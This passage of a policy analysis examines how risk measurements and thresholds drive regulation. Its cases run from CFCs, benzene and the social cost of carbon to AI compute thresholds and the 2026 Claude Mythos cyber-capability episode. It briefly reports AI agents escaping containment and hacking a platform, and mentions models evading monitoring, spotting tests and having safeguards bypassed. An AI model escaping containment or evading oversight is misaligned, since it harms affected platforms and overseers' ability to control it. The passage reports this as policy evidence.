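Sunstein explains the two outcomes mainly by what American officials thought their own country would gain and lose. The benefits of the Montreal Protocol were so large that the United States would have come out ahead even if it had acted alone. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required rich countries to cut greenhouse gases but placed no obligations on China or India, and prominent studies found that it would cost the United States far more than the country would gain. Sunstein's explanation suggests that measurement matters, because in both cases officials' decisions were roughly in line with the cost-benefit estimates. Daniel Magraw replied that such estimates are unreliable and that Sunstein's comparison understates how different the two problems are.

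The ozone and climate problems differ in scale. In 1987 rich countries used about 90% of CFCs and made nearly all of them, so a few governments and chemical companies could settle most of the matter among themselves. Reinstein negotiated with industry experts sitting behind him. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supplied most of the energy for nearly every business and household in the world.

CFCs had not been especially profitable, and DuPont could sell their replacements, but a coal company owns coal and can't easily sell anything else. Sceptics, some of them the same people, challenged the science in both disputes. Thomas thought that the ozone sceptics never acquired the "megaphone" that climate sceptics did. Andersen, who worked mostly with corporations, rarely met an ozone sceptic after 1990.

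Partisan identity explains less of the difference than people often assume, at least in the early years. The Senate ratified the Montreal Protocol unanimously under a Republican president, while no Republican in either chamber voted for the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022. But in 1997, before climate change became a test of party loyalty, senators of both parties voted 95 to 0 against a treaty like Kyoto because of its cost and its exemption for developing countries. Since then, partisanship has probably made it harder for new evidence to change anyone's position.

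Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) offer a better comparison because the risk is climate change but the industry is the same as in the ozone dispute. Companies adopted HFCs to replace CFCs, but HFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to reduce them. American manufacturers had alternatives to sell and supported the amendment. Donald Trump signed a law to cut HFCs in 2020, and in 2022 the Senate ratified the amendment by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour. Those Republicans had to accept much the same climate science that their party was resisting elsewhere, which suggests that disbelief is not the main obstacle to climate policy.

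The measurements still mattered. Without instruments, nobody would have known that CFCs were destroying ozone, and heatwaves would have seemed like chance events. Measurements also helped set the numbers in the rules, such as Britain's 2050 date, and led governments to tighten the ozone treaty once companies knew they could comply. But estimates of what a remedy would cost may have influenced officials as much as estimates of the danger did. In 2019, the British committee could recommend a stricter target at about the same cost as the old one, partly because the cost of electricity from new solar plants had fallen by almost 90% in a decade. Over the same decade, the IPCC's published range for climate sensitivity had widened.

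## Rules that tie action to a number

Reagan's economists had to be convinced before they supported a cut in CFCs. With a threshold rule, only the people who write the rule have to be persuaded by a measurement, perhaps decades before the officials who apply it take office.

American air pollution law provides some of the best evidence that tying action to a number can work. In the 1970s the EPA's main limit for airborne dust and soot was a yearly average of 75 micrograms per cubic metre, and factories in counties above the limit faced stricter controls. The economists Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone reported in 2005 that pollution fell by roughly 10 micrograms more in those counties than elsewhere. Officials had hardly more reason to worry about dust at 76 micrograms than at 74, so the rule is a more likely cause of the difference than anyone changing their mind.

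### The benzene decision

A law can also stop officials from acting until they have a number. The US Supreme Court read the workplace safety law this way in a 1980 case about benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. Two years earlier, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe, and set limits as low as was feasible for industry. It had good evidence that high exposures caused leukaemia, but had not estimated how many workers would die at the old limit.

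Five of the nine justices voted to strike down the new limit, though not all for the same reason. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the leading opinion that a safe workplace did not have to be "risk-free", and that OSHA first had to show that workers faced a significant risk and that the rule would reduce it. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. He denied that this put OSHA in a "mathematical straitjacket", but the agency has used one in a thousand as a guide ever since.

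OSHA then did the calculation, estimating in 1987 that 95 of every 1,000 workers exposed to 10 parts per million for 45 years would die of leukaemia as a result, compared with 10 of every 1,000 at 1 part per million. The estimate made the rule lawful, but OSHA adopted the same limit it had chosen in 1978. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan calculated in 1989 that exposures above 1 part per million during the delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths from leukaemia.

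Thurgood Marshall, one of the four dissenting justices, thought the decision would leave workers unprotected from hazards that nobody could yet measure. Later events partly support him. In 1989 OSHA set new or lower limits for 376 substances in a single rule, but an appeals court threw it out in 1992 because OSHA had not shown a significant risk for each substance. Many of OSHA's limits still date from around 1970. When the law requires a number before officials can act, missing data helps opponents of regulation. For CFCs, Congress had put the burden of proof on those opponents, which is why the EPA could ban most aerosols containing them before anyone had detected a loss of ozone.

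### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Economists project population, income and emissions, and use a climate model to work out how much one extra tonne would warm the world. They then estimate the damage in each future year, for example to crops and health, and discount it to today's value:

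social cost = sum over all years t of Dₜ / (1 + r)^t

where Dₜ is the extra damage in year t and r is the discount rate.

Presidents since Reagan have required federal agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules. Agencies usually assigned no value to cutting carbon dioxide emissions until 2007, when an appeals court rejected fuel economy standards for light trucks partly because that value was "certainly not zero". The Obama administration adopted a single figure for agencies to use in 2010.

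The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, later compared two official estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020. The Obama administration's was $50 and the first Trump administration's was $7, both in 2018 dollars and at a 3% discount rate. Suppose a rule would cost industry $300 million a year, cut emissions by 8 million tonnes and bring $60 million of other benefits, such as cleaner air.

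| | At $50 a tonne | At $7 a tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the emissions avoided | $400 million | $56 million |
| Other benefits | $60 million | $60 million |
| Cost | $300 million | $300 million |
| Net benefit | $160 million | −$184 million |

The rule breaks even at

(300 − 60) / 8 = $30 a tonne,

so it passes under Obama's value and fails under Trump's.

Climate science explains little of the gap. Trump's officials counted only damage inside the United States, while Obama's counted damage everywhere. In 2023 the EPA raised the figure to $190, partly because it had newer damage estimates and partly because it lowered the discount rate to 2%. Damage a century from now counts for more than two and a half times as much at 2% as at 3%. As with Stern's discount rate, climate measurements cannot settle which discount rate to use or whose damage to count.

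It is also unclear how often the social cost of carbon has changed a decision. Robert Hahn and Robert Ritz (2015) examined major federal rules issued since 2008 and found that including it generally did not change whether the preferred policy beat doing nothing. Many of those rules probably had enough other benefits, such as fuel savings, to pass anyway. The comparison leaves out rules that agencies never proposed because they expected them to fail, so it may understate the figure's influence.

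### Changing or dropping the number

In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group of officials that produced the social cost of carbon. That May, the White House told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly required it. Under that instruction, the invented rule would have a net cost of $240 million. No new climate finding prompted the change. The social cost of carbon rested on presidential orders and guidance, so a president could abandon it within months.

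The EPA's endangerment finding lasted longer because Congress had required the agency to act on such a finding. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA must regulate a pollutant from new vehicles if it judges that the pollutant contributes to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The Act sets no numerical threshold for endangerment. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases counted as air pollutants and that the EPA could not avoid the scientific question for policy reasons. That December, EPA staff concluded that the gases did endanger the public and emailed the conclusion to the White House, where officials refused to open the message. They presumably understood that the law would require rules once the conclusion was official.

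The EPA formally issued the finding in 2009, under Obama. The first Trump administration weakened the limits on vehicles and power plants that followed but left the finding in place, so the finding constrained the administration for those four years even though the administration had not been persuaded.

In February 2026 the EPA rescinded the finding and repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Five months earlier, the US National Academies had called the evidence of harm "beyond scientific dispute". The EPA mainly argued that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to regulate vehicles because of global climate change. Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington on the day it was published, and a group of states followed in March. The repeal stands unless a court blocks or overturns it. If the courts accept the EPA's legal argument,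 a later administration would need a new law to restore the finding, even if it had better measurements.

These cases suggest that the harder a threshold is to change, the more firmly it binds officials. Trump's officials could drop the social cost of carbon with a memo, but rescinding the endangerment finding required them to publish a proposal, take public comments and defend the result in court.

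### Training compute in European and Californian law

Legislators who regulate advanced AI can't count past deaths from a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Several have instead used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. For a standard language model this is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations. With 20 trillion tokens, it needs 1.2 × 10^25.

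Only the second of these would exceed the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply. A developer can argue that its model is less dangerous than its compute suggests, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as risky. The Commission can also change the threshold, but the European Parliament or national governments can block the change.

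California set its threshold at 10^26 operations in SB 53, passed in 2025. The law puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those duties include writing, implementing, complying with and publishing a safety framework, according to a California Assembly bill analysis. The framework must cover how the company identifies, assesses and reduces major risks (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). The law also includes a civil penalty, which the state's attorney general enforces.

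New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frameworks and incident reports. AEI, a conservative think tank, compares these laws with California's in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). It thinks mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Capability thresholds that companies set

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers set the thresholds in their frameworks by naming in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. One way to test for that capability is to ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare their success rates. If 10% succeed alone and 30% succeed with the model, the company then has to decide whether this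 tripling crosses its threshold and what safeguards to add.

Companies, not California, choose these thresholds. The state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, but the company can rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, according to TIME, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. A company under pressure from competitors can therefore change its thresholds, much as the White House could change the social cost of carbon.

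Leaving companies this freedom is defensible. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later laws, since the companies have much of the expertise and a premature rule might entrench a bad policy. But a threshold can exclude the events that legislators most want to learn about. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

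State officials now want to set more of the rules themselves. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) includes recommendations for baseline standards written by the state, emergency shutdown orders, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. These proposals are not yet binding.

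### The classified benchmark

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 uses measured capability instead of compute to determine which AI models it covers. The order followed Anthropic's announcement of a model with unusual hacking skills. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* explains that federal agencies must develop a classified process for testing how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and decide what level of skill makes a model "covered". Developers of covered models can then choose whether to give the government up to 30 days of early access.

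Classifying the tests could help keep attackers and developers from learning what is in them. But it also prevents outsiders from checking the result, and the benchmark therefore loses one of the main advantages of a risk measurement. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, a commentary on a leaked draft, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) warn that an opaque benchmark could let officials pick winners and losers, although they think the security benefits are worth that risk. CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes that the final order gives the White House chief of staff a role in designating covered models, which may leave room for political judgement even after the tests are done.

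| Threshold | Whom it binds | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU: 10^25 training operations | Developers | European Commission, subject to a veto |
| California: 10^26 training operations | Developers | State legislature |
| Capability thresholds in company frameworks | The company, where a law such as SB 53 requires it to comply; otherwise no one | The company |
| June 2026 order: classified benchmark | Federal agencies, which must develop it; no developer | The president and the agencies |

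None of these thresholds obliges a government to restrict a dangerous model, the way the Clean Air Act obliged the EPA to limit vehicle emissions. An official in Brussels or Washington who receives an alarming test result still has to be persuaded to restrict the model.

### Compute, loss or measured capability

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another trigger in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki recommends tracking pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they reach a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The proposal does not bind any company.

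Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied two weeks later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward it for good answers. The figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, show how much this can matter.

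| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 is more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Developers can also change the measured loss without changing what a model can do. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose one company splits a passage into 100 tokens and its model has an average loss of 0.90. If another company splits the same passage into 130 tokens, an equally good model will have a loss of

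(100 × 0.90) / 130 ≈ 0.69.

Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, so the second model would seem to have reached that range, while the first would seem far from it. Measuring loss per character would fix this problem, but it would not correct for differences in training data or test format.

Kaplan lastly objects that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warns that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Anthropic has an interest here, since a limit on loss per token would apply to its models first. That interest doesn't affect the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3, however, because both models are OpenAI's.

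Kaplan's article reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. This is a problem for rules based on compute, because those models fall below California's threshold, although some or all of them may still be above Europe's. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, argues that the finding also undermines proposals for international agreements that would monitor only large computing clusters. A reply notes that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

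Kaplan would combine several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These quantities reflect the danger more directly than compute does but are harder to measure. If a law applied to models with a METR time horizon above 10 hours, a model measured at 8 hours could have a true horizon anywhere from 4 to 16 hours because of the choice of tasks alone, and its developer would have a strong incentive to argue for the lower end. Pachocki also expects models to become better at recognising when they are being tested.

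Developers can estimate a model's compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. A sensible law would probably use a low compute threshold to decide which developers have to test their models, and the test results to decide what they have to do next. The European law already works partly this way, but it leaves the second decision mostly to the judgement of the developer and the Commission. The compute threshold will still need regular revision. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 10^24 in two years, and the law would no longer presume that it was risky.

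## Claude Mythos and the White House, April to June 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that the company would not release it to the public. No American law required the government to respond, but within ten weeks an administration that had mocked worries about AI safety had warned the largest banks, drafted a system for reviewing new models before release, and ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two newer models. Officials seem to have believed in the danger early, mostly because of what the company told them. Independent test results became public only later.

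### A government opposed to AI safety rules

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how widely Trump's officials shared this view. On his first day back in office, Trump had revoked an order by President Biden that made developers give the Commerce Department the results of their own safety tests. In June 2025 the department took the word "safety" out of the name of its AI testing body, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). As late as 20 March 2026, the White House published proposals for AI legislation that would leave companies largely free, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*

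The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the company sought extra limits on military use of its models. Contract talks failed, and in March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company challenged that designation in court.

A warning from Anthropic was therefore unwelcome, and it came from a source officials distrusted. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI until late March, had accused advocates of AI safety of "fearmongering" to get rules that suited them. The suspicion had some basis, since a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it. If prior commitments decided what officials believed, we would expect officials to have dismissed the warning.

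### What officials saw before the launch

Anthropic warned officials about Mythos before announcing it. On 29 March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the company was privately telling senior officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (Varghese, 2026) relays a CNBC report that Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, held a call with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and two security companies a week before the launch. They asked how secure the companies' models were and how to respond to cyberattacks. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* places such a call later in April, but CNBC published its report on 10 April, so at least one call must have taken place by then.

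On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), some people familiar with the meeting took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about the financial system and unrelated to the dispute. Three days later Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". This suggests officials were alarmed before they had finished examining the evidence.

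It is unclear exactly what they had seen. Anthropic said it had briefed senior officials on the model's "full capabilities" for attack and defence, according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. Those briefings may have included test scores. The examples the company gave in public were closer to vivid cases than to risk measurements. It said Mythos had found thousands of flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, and described an attack in which a hacker's website could read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

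Bessent and Vance also had worries that could not have come from testing the model. Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* reports that threats to payment systems helped trigger Bessent's concern about AI, and that Mythos added to it. Vance was alarmed mainly because such models could attack infrastructure run by local authorities, which lack the tools to defend it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Jerusalem Post.

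By mid-April even some sceptics accepted that the danger was real. Bessent called Mythos "a step function change in abilities" (a sudden jump), according to the Miami Herald. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks, a longstanding critic of Anthropic, thought the hacking risk was more real than the risks in the company's other warnings. One reason may be that the administration already worried about Chinese and criminal hackers, so it objected less to the warning than to Anthropic itself.

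### What the AI Security Institute measured

The British AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* after Bessent had arranged his meeting with the banks, since it mentions the announcement of 7 April. It reports two kinds of test. One kind is "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

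Each of these exercises tests skills in isolation, but a real attacker has to combine many of them. The institute therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking complete control, and the institute estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete them.

Mythos was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps is probably a better measure of the improvement because it includes partial progress.

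A low success rate can still be alarming, since an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders, while the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but the institute could not say whether Mythos could attack well-defended ones.

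In May the institute published results for a newer version, which Anthropic's partners were using. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that this version took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the earlier version. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. But the newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done.

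The institute first tested an early version of Mythos, so it may have begun testing before the launch and told American officials privately what it found. No press account of the calls and briefings mentions this.

| Date in 2026 | Independent results made public | US government |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | None | Senior officials receive private warnings from Anthropic |
| 7 April | None | Bessent and Powell warn the banks |
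| After 7 April | AI Security Institute: network takeover in 3 of 10 attempts | Opposes wider access to Mythos |
| May | AI Security Institute: 6 of 10 for the newer version | Drafts an order on reviewing models, then postpones it |
| 2 June | None | Trump signs the order |
| 11 June | Epoch AI reviews the public evidence | None |
| 12 June | None | Commerce Department restricts two newer models |

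Officials could have learned about the trend much earlier. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could handle was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months. The revision raised the implied yearly increase from about 2.8-fold to about 5.9-fold. The White House published its proposals against regulation a month after the second estimate. Its officials may never have seen the figures, but the sequence fits Kingdon's view that an indicator usually needs something more dramatic to draw attention to it, in this case a specific model, Claude Mythos.

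### How large the advance was

Some security specialists thought the response to Mythos was overblown, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). In June the research organisation Epoch AI tried to settle the question using all the public evidence it could find.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a weakness in software from exploiting it. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of tests into one index and compared Mythos with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), so on trend a model this good would have arrived in about November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

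Epoch AI was less sure how much better Mythos was at finding weaknesses. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and people who search much harder will find more flaws even with the same tools. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, had already used other AI scanners on it. A scan with Mythos then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

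This uncertainty hardly matters to an official deciding whether to strengthen the government's computers, because other models would soon catch up whether Mythos was three months ahead or more. Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, said in April that other companies would have similar systems within months, and that freely downloadable Chinese models would follow within 18 months. The size of the lead matters more for deciding whether to restrict Mythos but not its rivals. Epoch AI's review appeared nine days after Trump signed his order, so it can't have influenced the order.

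### The order Trump postponed

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The White House was also considering an executive order on reviewing new models before release. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* quotes a source who said officials were already working on one testing framework, for AI used by government bodies, before Mythos appeared. Biden's order also contained some of the same ideas. Mythos may therefore have done more to create an opportunity for these proposals than to shape their content.

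Trump's advisers disagreed about how to respond to the warning. Hassett suggested that future models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug", and other officials quickly played this down, as Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reports. Sacks argued that Chinese and other foreign models would have advanced hacking skills within about six months, so the country should strengthen its systems now. He and Hassett seem to have agreed about the danger but not the remedy. A more precise test of Mythos would not have resolved this, because they disagreed partly about how much review would set back American companies in the race with China.

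The draft order would have let developers voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said he didn't want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China.

Sacks had phoned Trump that morning. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that develop advanced AI, made similar calls. Sacks feared that voluntary review would become a licence in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. No published account suggests that anyone on these calls disputed how well Mythos could hack.

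There was also pressure for testing. That week Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had urged the president to require it. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, 79% favoured government tests before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had also indicated support for the voluntary system. Access to the president seems to have mattered more than the number of supporters. Frazier and Rozenshtein also quote a source who gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation".

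Trump signed the order on 2 June. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes its text as nearly identical to a leaked draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR, 2026) identifies two notable changes: the Commerce Department joined the list of those to consult, and the maximum period of early access fell from 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. Researchers could estimate how long it takes to test a model properly, but according to CSIS the 30-day limit was probably a compromise within the administration, between officials worried about national security and others more sympathetic to the technology industry. Nothing in the order's section on models authorises a compulsory licence, according to the text published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

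### A reversal or almost no change

Platformer's column describes the spring of 2026 as a reversal. It says that an administration that had scrapped Biden's testing rules was now asking companies to submit their models for review, and that officials who had called fears about AI exaggerated now shared them. However, the column appeared before Trump postponed the order, and the White House later weakened the plans it described. The column's writer has a fiancé who works at Anthropic.

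CSIS thinks worries about Mythos did very little to change the administration's approach. Sharing models under the order was voluntary, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test theirs before release. The order is weak evidence of a new policy because it asked for roughly what these companies were already doing.

CSIS has the better case on the rules for companies, but much of the order concerned the government's own defences. It gave agencies 30 days to prioritise protecting their computer systems, and told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for companies and officials to coordinate repairs to software flaws. These measures were a direct response to what Mythos could do, and they placed little burden on AI companies. Officials apparently changed their beliefs a good deal and then acted where they faced the least opposition.

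### The June export controls

On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with safeguards that blocked help with hacking. It gave selected organisations Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreigners, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. The government had barred compulsory licensing ten days earlier, and critics said the new controls amounted to a licence anyway, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

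The reported reason was a weakness that let users get round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that concerns raised by Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, prompted the directive. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

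Far more testing was done before the launch. Anthropic says that the US government, the AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the safeguards. Nobody found a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks, but Anthropic warned at the launch that narrower methods probably existed for every model. Officials who understood these results should not have been very surprised by one narrow weakness, unless it was worse than Anthropic says. The Commerce Department, which sent the letter, also houses CAISI.

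Anthropic's main objection was that the weakness gave attackers little they couldn't already get. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, Fable 5 finds 6 of them with its safeguards bypassed, and a rival model on the market finds 5 of those 6. Withdrawing Fable 5 would then keep attackers from finding only one flaw. Officials could have tested this objection by running both models on the same programs. Anthropic says it reviewed the report that it believes prompted the directive and found that other models, including GPT-5.5, could do as much.

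Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but some outside specialists agreed. In *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic*, Alex Stamos, the security chief of an AI-coding company, said that other models could already find this kind of flaw. Officials may have had classified evidence to the contrary, but the public record suggests that a single report outweighed the earlier test results.

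The White House may also have had too few people who could interpret such evidence. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports friction between Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, over who should lead the response. Cairncross's senior policy adviser was about to leave, which would further reduce the administration's technical expertise.

On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed some trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Zimmermann (2026), in *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

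- look for security risks and deal with them,
- work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and
- report malicious activity.

Officials and the company worked on the safeguards during those weeks and presumably tested the changes. But the reported conditions were promises about future conduct, and none required the models to reach a particular score. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments.

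### Was it the model or the company?

The dispute with the Pentagon may also explain the controls. In April, Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) called the subject a "hot potato" for officials because of the feud. Kahn notes that GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos in the AI Security Institute's tests, yet the government paid less attention to how widely OpenAI shared it. In June the government restricted Fable 5 but not GPT-5.5, although Anthropic's critics and defenders could have run the same comparison on both models.

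The difference in treatment during the spring has a more innocent explanation. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 was close to the early version of Mythos but well behind the one Anthropic's partners received in April. Officials who had seen the stronger version might reasonably have worried about it more. Some of the government's actions in those months are also hard to explain by hostility to the company. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the meeting a sign of a thaw. The National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products.

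Measured capability explains the June directive less well, because its reported cause was a weakness that gave users abilities they could find elsewhere. Simple revenge against Anthropic is also an unlikely explanation, because in late June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners at the administration's request. But the feud may have made officials more ready to believe the worst about Anthropic's safeguards and less willing to settle the matter informally.

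If the government had published beforehand which test results would lead to restrictions, anyone could have checked whether it treated OpenAI's and Anthropic's models alike. The June order instead called for classified benchmarks, and in August the White House went through its evaluation framework with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and others but would not make it public (Fortune, 2026).

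## AI evaluations in legislation and official advice

The White House kept its evaluation framework private, but state legislatures and expert panels usually publish the evidence they rely on. In California, whose record is especially useful, the governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 for lacking evidence, commissioned experts to supply some, and signed a weaker bill a year later. AI evaluations clearly became part of the argument for the second bill, but it is harder to find a provision that would have been different without them.

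### The veto of SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, report incidents within 72 hours and hire outside auditors every year from 2026.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he refused to settle for a solution not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the largest models' most basic uses, and that it didn't cover smaller models, which might be as dangerous. He agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. In a statement from his office, Wiener replied that any suggestion that the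 bill lacked empirical evidence was "patently absurd".

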